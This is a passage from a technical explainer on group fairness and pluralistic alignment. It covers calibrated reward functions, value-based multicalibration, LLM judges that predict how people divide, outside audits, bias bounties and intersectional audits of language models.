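Suppose 100 volunteers have the same mix of race and gender as the population in the ten-image example, and the quotas for a panel of ten require five women and two Black people. About 21% of the valid panels have no Black women, so MaxEntropy would choose such a panel about one time in five. Random selection makes the same gap less likely to recur from panel to panel, but it does not guarantee that any single panel will include Black women.

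de Azevedo and Gölz compared MaxEntropy with LexiMin, an existing algorithm that makes the lowest selection probabilities among the volunteers as high as possible. On a normalised count of the different combinations in each panel, MaxEntropy scored 0.914 and LexiMin 0.823. An older heuristic scored 0.908, so most of the difference reflects a weakness of LexiMin, which draws from a small number of panels. MaxEntropy was also less fair to individuals. The volunteer with the lowest chance of selection had a 3.4% chance on average, compared with 8.0% under LexiMin. A variant that keeps LexiMin's probabilities but otherwise maximises randomness scored 0.910 on diversity, although it is slower and solved fewer problems.

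The team also removed the quotas for one attribute at a time and checked whether the panels still met them. For many of the removed quotas, LexiMin had no chance of producing a panel that met them. MaxEntropy usually did at least as well as LexiMin, and often better. The test matters for groups that the organisers did not think to list.

### Presence, views and interests

MPR measures how often a group appears in the outputs. It measures how the images portray the group only if the class includes attributes for that. For example, a set of hospital photographs could include the right number of Black women but show all of them as cleaners. Appearing in images also doesn't give a group a say, unlike having members on a panel who can argue and vote.

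Even on a panel, including a member of a group does not ensure that the group's views are heard. In the ratings Ali and colleagues collected, women disagreed considerably with one another, so a panel with the right number of women could still lack a view that many women hold. Distributional pluralism comes closer to representing views because it matches how often people give each answer rather than who is included.

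In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) define representation by how much people value a set of responses. Suppose 100 people need a list of ten responses, so every ten people have a claim to one place. If 20 people all value some unlisted response at 0.8 or more, the list must contain at least two responses that are each valued at 0.8 or more by at least one of the 20. The same rule applies to every large enough group, and it requires no list of groups or attributes.

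A procedure that always finds such a list gives each person one unit of money and sets the price of each response at ten. It gradually lowers a threshold from the highest value anyone gives a response. Once the people who value a response at or above the threshold have ten units left between them, they buy it and it joins the list. If the 20 people had bought only one response by the time the threshold reached 0.8, they would have at least ten units left and could buy the response they all value.

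This guarantee has its own gaps. A group smaller than a tenth of the population is not guaranteed any of the ten places, and a group counts as represented even if only one member highly values a selected response. The method also requires knowing how much each person values each response. Kraiczy and colleagues envision a chatbot that gets this information from AI simulations of individuals, so the result depends on how faithful the simulations are. Their experiments tested how well the selected responses represented the simulated people, not the real people being simulated.

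A group can also have its view on the list without being better off. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot could illustrate its answers with photographs of students from every income group in the right proportions, but low-income applicants would still miss out on financial aid if the answers did not mention the grant.

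## Predicting disagreement when group membership is unknown

GLHF works only if the developer knows which groups each user belongs to. Preference datasets often lack this information. Many record only the response that most annotators preferred. Others record the vote count, such as 7 of 10 annotators preferring response A, but not who those seven were.

A developer can still try to predict how people will divide. Researchers have tried three approaches, which differ mainly in what they sort into groups:

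| Approach | Training data | What it groups | Input for a new case | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reward functions | Vote shares for pairs of responses | Nothing | The prompt and responses | A share of reward functions preferring each response |
| Value groups | Labels with a reason, a value or the annotator's traits | Judgements | The item and a value group | A probability for that value group |
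| Question groups | Answers marked right or wrong | Questions | The question and answer | A probability that the answer is right |

### Several reward functions

If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, a single reward function that scores A higher leaves no trace of the other 30%. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace it with a set of reward functions, each with a weight. Let $\hat p$ be the total weight of the functions that score the first response in a pair higher, and $p^*$ the share of annotators who prefer that response. The set is *pairwise calibrated* with error $\varepsilon$ if

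$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p - p^*)^2\bigr] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average covers prompts and pairs of responses from the original model.

The developer then trains one language model on each reward function. A chatbot could show the answers of all these models (Overton pluralism), let each user choose a model (steerable pluralism), or pick a model at random for each request in proportion to the weights (distributional pluralism).

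Matching every pair does not determine how opinions combine. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B on one prompt, and 70% prefer C to D on another. Two very different populations fit these figures:

| Preferred responses | Two camps | Mixed opinions |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 70% | 40% |
| A and D | 0% | 30% |
| B and C | 0% | 30% |
| B and D | 30% | 0% |

Two reward functions, one favouring A and C with weight 0.7 and one favouring B and D with weight 0.3, are perfectly calibrated for both populations. If users choose between the two resulting models, everyone in the first population finds one that suits them on both prompts, but 60% of people in the second do not. A developer cannot determine from vote shares which population is real.

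The same problem arises on a single prompt with three responses. If half of the annotators rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50 and B is nobody's favourite. Every pair also splits 50–50 if all six rankings are equally common, but then B is the favourite of a third of the annotators. Halpern and colleagues note that telling these cases apart requires richer questions, such as asking people to pick the best of several responses.

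### How many reward functions are enough

Halpern and colleagues proved that some set of $\lceil 1/(4\varepsilon) \rceil$ equally weighted reward functions achieves an error of at most $\varepsilon$, regardless of population size. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward function, then on a pair where a share $p^*$ of the population prefers the first response, the share among the $k$ annotators has variance $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The average squared error over all possible draws is therefore at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one draw has an error no larger than that.

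A typical error of 10 percentage points, which means $\varepsilon = 0.01$, takes 25 reward functions. Reducing it to 5 points takes 100.

The proof shows that a small set exists, but a developer cannot build one by copying annotators' full preferences, because nobody judges every pair. Finding a perfectly calibrated set from vote shares is NP-hard, even for one prompt with exact shares. Part of the difficulty is that some combinations of shares are impossible. Suppose 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. These shares add up to 240%, but any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so the total cannot exceed 200%. With many responses, checking for such contradictions is itself NP-hard.

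The guarantee also gives small groups little protection. Removing a group that makes up 10% of the population changes any vote share by at most 10 points, which adds at most 0.01 to the squared error of a perfect set. A set could therefore leave out that group completely and still meet $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Multicalibration prevents this for large enough groups, but only if the group class includes them.

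Halpern and colleagues also want to keep extreme views out of the set. They measure how often each reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and prove that removing the worst outliers raises the calibration error by a limited amount. The result is weak when people disagree a lot. In one of their datasets, an average of 63% of annotators sided with the majority, so every reward function disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. A reward function counts as an outlier only if its disagreement rate exceeds a multiple of the lowest possible rate. With a multiple of 3, that threshold is above 100%, so no reward function can be an outlier. The measure also cannot distinguish a harmful view from a legitimate one that few people hold.

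### A low bar in the experiments

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build a set by training the reward functions one at a time. The first learns to match the vote shares. Each later one learns from the remaining errors, and the procedure then adjusts all the weights. They trained eight reward functions on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

On new prompts, two to four reward functions predicted vote shares better than any single one could, and improvements levelled off at about six. However, the comparison treats a single reward function as predicting 0% or 100% for every pair, so its squared error on a 70–30 split is at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Two equally weighted reward functions that always disagree predict 50% for every pair, so their squared error on the same split is only $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

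In general, if $p$ is the majority's share, the difference between these two errors is

$$(1-p)^2 - (p - 0.5)^2 = 0.75 - p.$$

Two opposite reward functions that have learned nothing therefore beat the best single one whenever the average majority is below 75%:

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority | Advantage of always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 |
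| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are therefore more informative, but the votes in PersonalLLM come from other reward models rather than people. A fairer comparison would use a single reward function that predicts a probability for each pair, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

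Having so few votes also makes it hard to tell how close a set is to the true shares. If 70% of the population prefers a response and four people vote, even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3/4 = 0.0525$ from the observed share.

The reward functions in each set ranked responses differently, but in the published examples the differences were mostly in style. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five reward functions all gave their highest scores to cautious answers that varied in tone, emphasis and length. Such a set may capture disagreement about writing style but not about values.

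### Grouping judgements by value

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, use more information about each judgement. Their method, MC-STL, forms groups in one of three ways:

- **Reasons.** An algorithm turns each annotator's written reason into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts similar reasons into clusters. A language model summarises each cluster, and a psychologist chooses the largest number of clusters that remain distinct.
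- **A list of values.** A language model links each judgement to one or more values on an established list, such as security or tradition. Psychologists checked 3,000 of these links and accepted 95%.
- **Annotators' traits.** Where the dataset records age, gender or ethnicity, these traits define the groups.

The first two methods group judgements rather than people. In an example about whether to wake up a boyfriend who sleeps too long, the judgement linked to care supports waking him, and the judgement linked to autonomy opposes it. The same person could give a care-based reason in this case and an autonomy-based reason in another.

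MC-STL learns a numerical representation of each group and adds it to the representation of the text, so predictions for the same text can differ by group. For ordinary labels, a penalty during training pushes the predictions for each group towards that group's rate of positive labels. For comparisons between responses, MC-STL instead learns how strongly each group's choices follow the difference in reward.

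Parappan and Henao tested the method on moral judgements (ValuePrism), comparisons of chatbot responses (HH-RLHF), and safety ratings of conversations (DICES-990) and images (DIVE). The scores in the table are the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, except for HH-RLHF, where they are the share of comparisons the model gets right. Random guessing would score 0.5 on either measure.

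| Dataset | Groups | Trained on majority labels | Best other method given the groups | MC-STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism, duties | 3 clusters of reasons | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| ValuePrism, rights | 4 clusters of reasons | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| ValuePrism, listed values | 10 values | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| HH-RLHF | 7 values | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| DICES-990 | 14 traits | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
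| DIVE | 10 traits | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement came from using the groups at all, but MC-STL's own contribution was clearer in calibration. Parappan and Henao fitted a line to predicted and actual rates within each group, where a slope of 1 is ideal. The average slope was between 0.96 and 1.06 for MC-STL on every dataset, compared with 0.74 to 1.20 for the other methods that used the groups. On DICES-990, removing the penalty lowered MC-STL's average slope from 1.02 to 0.82.

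The paper calls this multicalibration, but the penalty compares only overall rates within each group and does not check each predicted value separately. The paper also does not prove that the trained model is multicalibrated.

The tests also gave the model information that a developer might not have. MC-STL chooses a cluster for each test case using the reason the annotator wrote for the judgement it has to predict, and that reason can reveal the judgement. Parappan and Henao expect users in deployment to supply a reason, pick values from a list or share personal traits. The method therefore helps when the training data lack demographic information, but it still needs information about the group when it makes a prediction.

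They also report that grouping raters removes much of the disagreement about each item. On DICES-990, grouping by gender alone removed 2%, while grouping by gender, ethnicity, age, location and education together removed 51%. But those five traits define up to 120 combinations, and each conversation had 60 raters, so many combinations must contain only one rater or none. A group of one has no disagreement, so part of the 51% would appear even if the traits were unrelated to the ratings.

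Calibration on one grouping did not always carry over to another. A model trained on the three clusters of reasons about duties was well calibrated for common values on the ten-value list, but not for rare ones. A model trained on the ten values was well calibrated on all three clusters. Training on inferred groups can therefore protect similar groups, but it is most likely to miss small ones.

### Grouping questions instead of people

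*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method that requires no information about the user. It estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct, using groups of questions. These groups are formed either by clustering questions with similar meanings or by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or requires high-school knowledge. A question can belong to several groups.

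The method starts with the language model's own confidence in its answer and corrects it using a set of answers marked right or wrong. The 2018 search-and-correct procedure tended to overfit because many of its cells contained few examples. Detommaso and colleagues changed the procedure so that it corrects all predictions above or below a cutoff instead of those in one narrow interval, adjusts them with a fitted curve instead of a constant shift, and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls.

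The table shows results averaged over four language models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. The squared errors use clusters of questions. The calibration errors for law and mathematics use groups based on yes-or-no questions, and the method did not see the subject labels.

| Correction | Squared error | Calibration error, law | Calibration error, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
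| None | 0.305 | 0.126 | 0.159 |
| One curve for all questions | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Multiaccuracy by logistic regression | 0.224 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 2018 procedure | 0.252 | 0.042 | 0.056 |
| Improved procedure | 0.225 | 0.009 | 0.023 |

Fitting one curve to all questions, without any groups, gave most of the benefit. The improved procedure had lower calibration error than the single curve on all 16 subjects, but the difference was usually small.

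Groups of questions suit this task because the correctness of an exam answer does not depend on who asks. Approval does depend on who asks, so a predicted approval rate can be exactly right for a question overall but far too low for city residents and far too high for country residents. Dividing the questions more finely would never reveal these errors.

### When correction helps at all

A single curve's strong performance fits a wider pattern. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset, each holding at least 0.5% of the data, and measured calibration error in the group where it was highest.

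On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually close to multicalibrated already. Simple neural networks, random forests and logistic regression gained little or nothing from correction on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a dataset of US mortgage applications called HMDA, correction reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07.

The table compares the 2018 procedure with *isotonic regression*, a standard method that uses no groups and replaces a model's scores with fitted probabilities while keeping their order. MEPS is a US survey of medical spending.

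| Model | Data | No correction | Isotonic regression | 2018 procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | MEPS | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | MEPS | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT | Online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56 | Product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as independent, was badly calibrated to begin with, and isotonic regression fixed most of the problem. On MEPS, the 2018 procedure's results, including accuracy, are identical for all six kinds of model. This suggests that the selected settings used all the training data for correction and none for the original models, so the procedure replaced those models instead of improving them.

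Larger models for text and images benefited more. The 2018 procedure reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression reduced it in four.

Correction also has drawbacks. Data set aside for it can't be used to train the original model, and on HMDA the split that was best for the worst group lowered a neural network's accuracy by about 2%. The algorithms were sensitive to their settings, and a full search for good settings could take hours.

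These findings are dated because the largest language model tested had about 90 million parameters, far fewer than current ones, and later algorithms such as MCGrad work better than the 2018 procedure. The practical advice still holds, so a developer can try ordinary calibration first and measure the error in each group before using a more demanding method.

That advice assumes the developer can measure each group. Hansen and colleagues defined their groups by recorded attributes or by words in the text. Low error on the groups a developer can measure does not show that error is also low for a group whose membership nobody recorded.

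### Judges that predict how people divide

More recent work applies calibration to language models that judge other models' responses. These judges normally pick the better response, but in *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to estimate the percentage of people who would prefer each response.

One version learns from vote shares, with ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs. Another learns by reinforcement from a single vote on each of 50,000 pairs. If the judge predicts a probability $p$ that people prefer response B, and $y$ is 1 when the voter does prefer it and 0 otherwise, its reward is

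$$1 - (p - y)^2.$$

This encourages an honest estimate even though the judge never sees a vote share. If 70% of people prefer B, predicting 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for predicting 1 and 0.75 for predicting 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on two small open models. They compared these versions with asking the untrained model for a probability, and with *temperature scaling*, which adjusts a model's confidence using one fitted number. They also swapped the order of the two responses to see whether the judge still preferred the same response.

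| Method | Squared error, Gemma 2 9B | Squared error, Qwen 2.5 7B | Same winner after swap, Gemma | Same winner after swap, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability | 0.126 | 0.182 | 73% | 50% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 | 80% | 65% |
| Training on ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 0.114 | 84% | 83% |
| Training on one vote per pair | 0.076 | 0.089 | 89% | 90% |

With the same total number of votes, training on more pairs worked better than training on precise vote shares for fewer pairs, although the two versions also used different training methods. Training made the judges much less sensitive to the order of the responses, but its advantage in calibration was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On Gemma, temperature scaling had a lower squared error than training on ten votes per pair, and a slightly lower calibration error than either trained version.

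Even the best judge was typically off by about 28 percentage points, though part of that error is noise from having only ten votes per test pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the votes by playing different personas. A separate test used real judgements from three human experts per pair. The Gemma judge trained on single votes agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But that test scored only the majority's choice, so it does not show whether the judges can predict how real people divide.

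Li and colleagues also measured calibration over all comparisons together, whereas the CaLLM method corrects a judge within many groups of comparisons. Neither approach shows which people are on each side of a split. A judge that correctly predicts a 70–30 split makes the same prediction whether the 30% are different people each time or the same minority on every question.

### What people lose when groups are inferred

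A woman over 50 knows that she belongs to the group "women over 50", so she can ask how accurate a model is for that group and object if her record gives the wrong age. She can do neither for a cluster of similar reasons. Its boundaries depend on the software that compares texts and on the number of clusters someone chose. For the judgements about duties, the psychologist preferred three clusters to four because the summaries of four repeated the same themes. With four clusters, some judgements would have been grouped with different ones without their writers knowing.

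Parappan and Henao see an advantage in grouping judgements, because it does not tie anyone to a fixed identity or assume that people with the same background think alike. Letting users choose their own values from a list would also give them back some control. But if one person's judgements fall into several clusters, there is no stable set of members who could compare experiences and complain together.

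Pairwise calibration does not assign people to groups, so it cannot misclassify anyone. However, its reward functions are unlabeled, and many different sets of functions fit the same votes. A religious minority could not establish from the votes alone that any of the functions represents its views.

Mistakes in inferred membership can also hide large errors. Suppose two equally large groups approve of a response at rates of 80% and 20%. A clustering algorithm puts a quarter of each group in the wrong cluster, and these mistakes are unrelated to approval. The clusters then have approval rates of 65% and 35%, and a predictor that gives those figures is perfectly calibrated on both clusters. But its average prediction for the first group is 57.5%, which is 22.5 points too low. Members of that group who were put in the wrong cluster get a prediction of 35%, although 80% of them approve. If the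 developer never recorded the real groups, neither the developer nor the members can see the error in the data.

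## What an outside auditor can establish

An outside auditor can prove that a model fails a group by testing its outputs on a new sample of people, without access to its internals or training data. The sample can include groups that the developer never recorded. These tests usually can't prove that the model serves every group well.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to check a model that predicts whether people approve of a response. The groups are all combinations of up to four of 20 attributes.

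1. The auditor recruits a random sample of 10,000 people and records their attributes and whether they approve of the response.
2. The auditor obtains the model's prediction for each person.
3. Using half of the sample, the auditor searches for the group where the average prediction is furthest from the approval rate.
4. The auditor measures the gap for that one group on the other half.

The model may also use information that the auditor never sees. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring company that has bought consumer data. The auditor in their paper sees only the protected attributes, the true outcome and the model's decision.

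The fourth step matters because a large search will find apparent failures even in a perfect model. Suppose everyone has a 70% chance of approving and the model predicts exactly that. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, each combination of exactly four attributes has about 312 members in the first half of the sample. Chance alone would make the model appear to be off by 10 percentage points or more for around ten of these 77,520 groups. In the second half the auditor tests only one group, chosen without looking at that half, so chance is much less likely to produce an apparent failure.

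Suppose the search picks out religious women over 50. The model gives each of them a 70% chance of approving, but only 58% of those in the first half approve. In the second half, 61% of the group's 625 members approve. By the earlier sampling formula, the true rate is at most 66.4% with 95% confidence, so the model's predictions for this group are at least 3.6 points too high.

### A confirmed group and a failed search

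Kearns and colleagues call such a group a certificate of unfairness. Anyone who can query the model and recruit members of the group can repeat the final test, so they don't have to trust the auditor's search method, which could even have been guesswork.

A search that finds no badly served group proves much less. The sample may contain too few members of such a group, or the group may not belong to the class being searched. The search may also miss a group within the class, because no known method searches large classes both quickly and reliably. Hsu and colleagues warn against treating a failed search by commercial optimisation software as proof of fairness. Such software owes some of its speed to numerical shortcuts and pruning rules that can cause it to report wrongly that no solution exists. Their method can certify that no large gap exists, but only for the restricted groups and bell-curve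 data described earlier.

### Training against an auditor

The training game that Kearns and colleagues played on crime data, mentioned earlier, sets a learner against an auditor. It measures the violation for a group $g$ as

$$v(g) = \Pr(g(x) = 1,\ y = 0)\cdot\bigl|\text{FP} - \text{FP}_g\bigr|,$$

where FP is the overall false positive rate and $\text{FP}_g$ is the group's. The first factor is the share of all cases that belong to the group and have a negative outcome. The developer sets a limit $\gamma$ on the violation. In each round:

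1. The learner chooses the classifier with the lowest error plus penalties, based on all the groups that the auditor has named so far.
2. The auditor looks for the group with the largest violation under the average of the learner's classifiers so far, and names it if the violation exceeds $\gamma$.

A named group $g$ adds $C\,(v(g) - \gamma)$ to the learner's loss. In the experiments $C$ was 10, so exceeding the limit by 0.01 added as much to the loss as 10 percentage points of error. Each player responds to all of the other's past moves, which discourages the learner from helping the latest group by harming an earlier one. The final model picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each case.

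If both players could solve their learning problems perfectly, one version of this game would come close to the best possible trade-off in a polynomial number of rounds. The experiments used a simpler version that is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, and both players used linear regression as a shortcut.

The Communities and Crime dataset describes 1,994 US communities, not individual people. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. Each group was defined by a threshold on a weighted sum of the 18 protected attributes, including the racial make-up of the residents and of the police force, and average incomes by race. The table combines results from the original paper and a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018).

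| Classifier | Error | Largest violation found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a fairness limit | 12% | 0.026 |
| Trained with an intermediate limit | 16% | Below 0.005 |
| Trained to remove all violations | 21% | 0 |
| Always predicting low crime | 30% | 0 |

For a group whose low-crime communities make up 10% of all communities, the intermediate limit reduces the largest possible gap in false positive rates from 26 points to less than 5.

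Regression found only these violations, so larger ones may have existed. The follow-up therefore included an exhaustive check using two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents. Of 400 groups, 61% had a violation above 0.02 before the fairness penalties took effect, and the largest was 0.028. After 1,300 rounds, every group's violation was below 0.0028.

The shortcut clearly worked in that case. This doesn't contradict the theory, which implies only that every efficient method must fail on some data. But the check used only two attributes, few enough to search exhaustively, so it doesn't show that regression finds the worst group when there are 18 attributes. Results on other data were mixed. The game settled on a dataset of law students, but was still fluctuating after 180,000 rounds on a dataset about incomes.

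Kearns and colleagues measured every violation on their training data, so their experiments lack the test on new data that an outside audit needs. An outside auditor should also use a different search method, because a model trained until regression finds no violation will tend to pass an audit that uses the same regression.

### Meeting the guarantee without protecting a group

A developer can also choose a guarantee's terms so that it does nothing for a particular group, a danger Rothblum and Yona warn about.

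Suppose a city and the surrounding country have equally many residents, and 80% of city residents but only 20% of country residents approve of a response. Suppose also that no other recorded feature is related to approval or to where people live. If the developer deletes the record of where people live, predicting 50% for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated on every group that the remaining features can define, but it is 30 points too low for city residents and 30 points too high for country residents. An auditor cannot find this error using the developer's records, but can find it by asking people where they live.

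Narrowing the class of groups has a similar effect. A developer could list only single attributes, which would hide the earlier failure on combinations of race and gender, or set a minimum group size of 5% to leave out a minority of 4%. The size-weighted measure $v(g)$ can also hide a large gap, since a limit of 0.005 allows a gap of 50 percentage points for a group whose members with negative outcomes make up 1% of the population.

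For preferences, the benchmark is the easiest thing to manipulate, since GLHF is measured only against lotteries over the developer's own drafts. If a group values the only two drafts at 0.2 and 0.3, always giving its members the second meets the standard, even if someone could write a response they would value at 0.9. Rothblum and Yona conclude that the groups and the benchmark need separate scrutiny. Auditors should therefore bring their own attributes and candidate responses.

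### Bias bounties

A single auditor will not think of every group. A bias bounty pays members of the public for the failures they find. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a version that checks submissions and repairs the model automatically.

Participants submit a rule that defines a group, along with a model that does better on that group than the existing one. They have to submit a rule so that they can't just hand-pick a list of mistakes. The better model shows that improvement is possible, which a high error rate alone does not. For example, a face-recognition system may do badly on blurry photographs because no system could do well on them.

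The organiser tests each submission on data that participants cannot see. Let $\mu$ be the group's share of this data and $\Delta$ the amount by which the submitted model lowers the group's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. The organiser accepts the submission if $\mu\Delta$ is at least $\tfrac34\varepsilon$, for a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$. From then on, the system uses the submitted model for members of the group and the old model for everyone else.

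An accepted submission that lowers a group's loss by $\Delta$ lowers the overall loss by $\mu\Delta$, where $\mu$ is the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 20% of the population and its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by 2 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, every accepted submission lowers the overall loss by at least $\varepsilon/2$, so the organiser can accept at most $2/\varepsilon$ of them. If the reward is proportional to $\mu\Delta$, the organiser can also calculate the maximum total payout in advance.

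Because groups overlap, a new model can increase the loss of a group that an earlier submission had helped. After each update, the organiser therefore checks whether any earlier version of the system did better on any accepted group. If the difference is large enough, the system sends that group's members back to the better version. The average loss of each accepted group then stays within $\varepsilon/\mu$ of the lowest it has ever been, where $\mu$ is the group's share of the population. This bound gives small groups little protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it allows a rise of 5 points for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 20 points for one that makes up 5%.

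### Reusing the test data

Every answer from the organiser reveals something about the test data. If participants could see exact scores, they could try thousands of random rules, keep the ones that happened to score well, and combine them into a model that works only on the test set.

Globus-Harris and colleagues limit this by announcing only whether each submission is accepted. Since at most $2/\varepsilon$ answers can be acceptances, $U$ submissions can produce at most about $U^{2/\varepsilon}$ different sequences of answers, far fewer than the $2^U$ that would otherwise be possible. The test set has to be large enough to give reliable answers along all of these sequences. With probability $1 - \delta$, it is if the number of examples $n$ satisfies

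$$n \ge \frac{65\,\ln(2U/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 689,000 examples for a thousand submissions and 1.14 million for a million submissions. The number of submissions therefore has little effect, but even a thousand require a large sample. At this threshold the organiser would also reject any improvement for a group smaller than 5% of the population, however large the improvement. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would reduce that minimum to 0.5% but raise the requirement for a million submissions to 1.1 billion examples. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that adding noise to the answers could reduce the number of examples required, about tenfold at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

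Eighty-three students in 36 teams tried the idea on US census data. Teams that combined their own ideas about groups with automated searches did better than teams that used only automated searches. One of the most successful teams cut the overall error rate from 28.0% to 16.7% in 15 steps, but 97% of that improvement came from the first two steps, which introduced new models for men and for women. Together these groups cover everyone, so most of the gain came from replacing a weak starting model rather than from finding a neglected minority.

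The final step reduced the error rate from 56% to 32% for a group of only 0.09% of people. The trial left out the safeguard and showed teams their exact scores on the test data, so small late gains like this one may be due to chance.

Real bounties have been smaller and less formal. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) identifies five programmes launched between 2021 and 2024, all time-limited contests run by US organisations. In the first, Twitter offered $7,000 in prizes for finding harms caused by its image-cropping tool, and human judges scored the entries. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US non-profit, objected that giving more points for harms that affect more people discourages participants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Rewards proportional to $\mu\Delta$ have the same effect, because halving the size of a group halves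 the payment for the same improvement.

### Audits of language models

Recent audits have tested how language models treat combinations of attributes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, added attributes to existing fairness tests without changing the correct answers. For example, "female employee" became "older female employee". They ran the resulting 479,066 test items on ten models. The added attributes introduced some errors and removed others, so an average score could hide changes in both directions. The ranking of the models also changed. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that outcomes could be uneven across combined groups even when measured disparities were low.

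A combined group can look unusual just because the effects of its separate attributes add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects add up, the model's ratings of Muslim women are $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points from the reference across the two scales, further than for either attribute alone. Many audits would report this as a special bias against the combination. Rahul and colleagues instead fit a statistical model in which the effects of all attributes add up, and look for pairs of attributes that depart from it.

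In 150 artificial datasets, each with 738 pairs and no real interactions, the usual criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, compared with 0.09 for the new method. In a test with planted interactions of known size, the new method found 84% of them, and a corrected version of the usual criterion found 32%. Rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale caused the new method to raise a false alarm in 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%.

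In an audit of 13 open models using 10,000 invented Indian personas, the new method flagged 3.0% of pairs, while the usual criterion flagged 7.1%. The strongest interactions in every model were between gender identity and sexual orientation. The main search found no interaction between caste and class because it had too little data on those combinations, but 12 of the 13 models showed one when the team changed the attributes of individual personas and compared the answers.

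A guarantee about every group depends on the total error, whether or not the attributes interact. In the example, Muslim women are 5 points from the reference either way. But the distinction helps a developer decide what to fix. Correcting the average error for each single attribute value completely removes purely additive errors, while correcting interactions requires including combinations of attributes in the group class.

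### What a preference audit adds

These audits use invented people or questions with fixed answers. They can show that a model treats descriptions of people differently, but not whether real people in those groups like its responses. To audit preferences, an auditor has to ask those people. Old judgements are of limited use because they may not show what people think of the responses a bounty participant's new policy would give.

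One fixed lottery that clearly beats the policy in one listed group is enough to disprove GLHF's guarantee, which suggests a practical test. The auditor recruits members of the group and shows each one a response from the policy and another from the lottery, without saying which is which. Each member picks the better response. With about 740 members, the auditor can estimate the average margin to within 10 points with 95% confidence. As with prediction, the auditor must choose the group and the lottery before collecting this data.

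Testing a personalised policy also requires many different users, because an auditor with one account sees only how the policy responds to one kind of person. The auditor could recruit people to use their own accounts, with their existing settings and memories, but this exposes private information. Artificial accounts avoid that problem, though real people still have to judge the responses.

The auditor must also record sensitive attributes, which some people will refuse to disclose. If refusals are more common among dissatisfied members of a group, the audit will underestimate that group's dissatisfaction. The auditor may group people differently from the developer, for example when someone tells the auditor that they are religious but never told the chatbot. Poor results for religious people could then mean that the policy serves them badly, or that the system has no record of their religion.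 To distinguish between these explanations, the auditor needs to know which groups the system has recorded for each user.

### What the law requires

Courts have not always recognised combinations of attributes. Hsu and colleagues cite *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a US case from the 1970s in which five Black women argued that the company's seniority system discriminated against them. The court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly because the judge feared that protected classes would multiply.

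New York City's rules for automated hiring tools, enforced since 2023 under Local Law 144, require an independent auditor to compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor may leave a category out of the main comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The rules do not cover age, religion or disability, and they set no limit on the gap in selection rates between groups.

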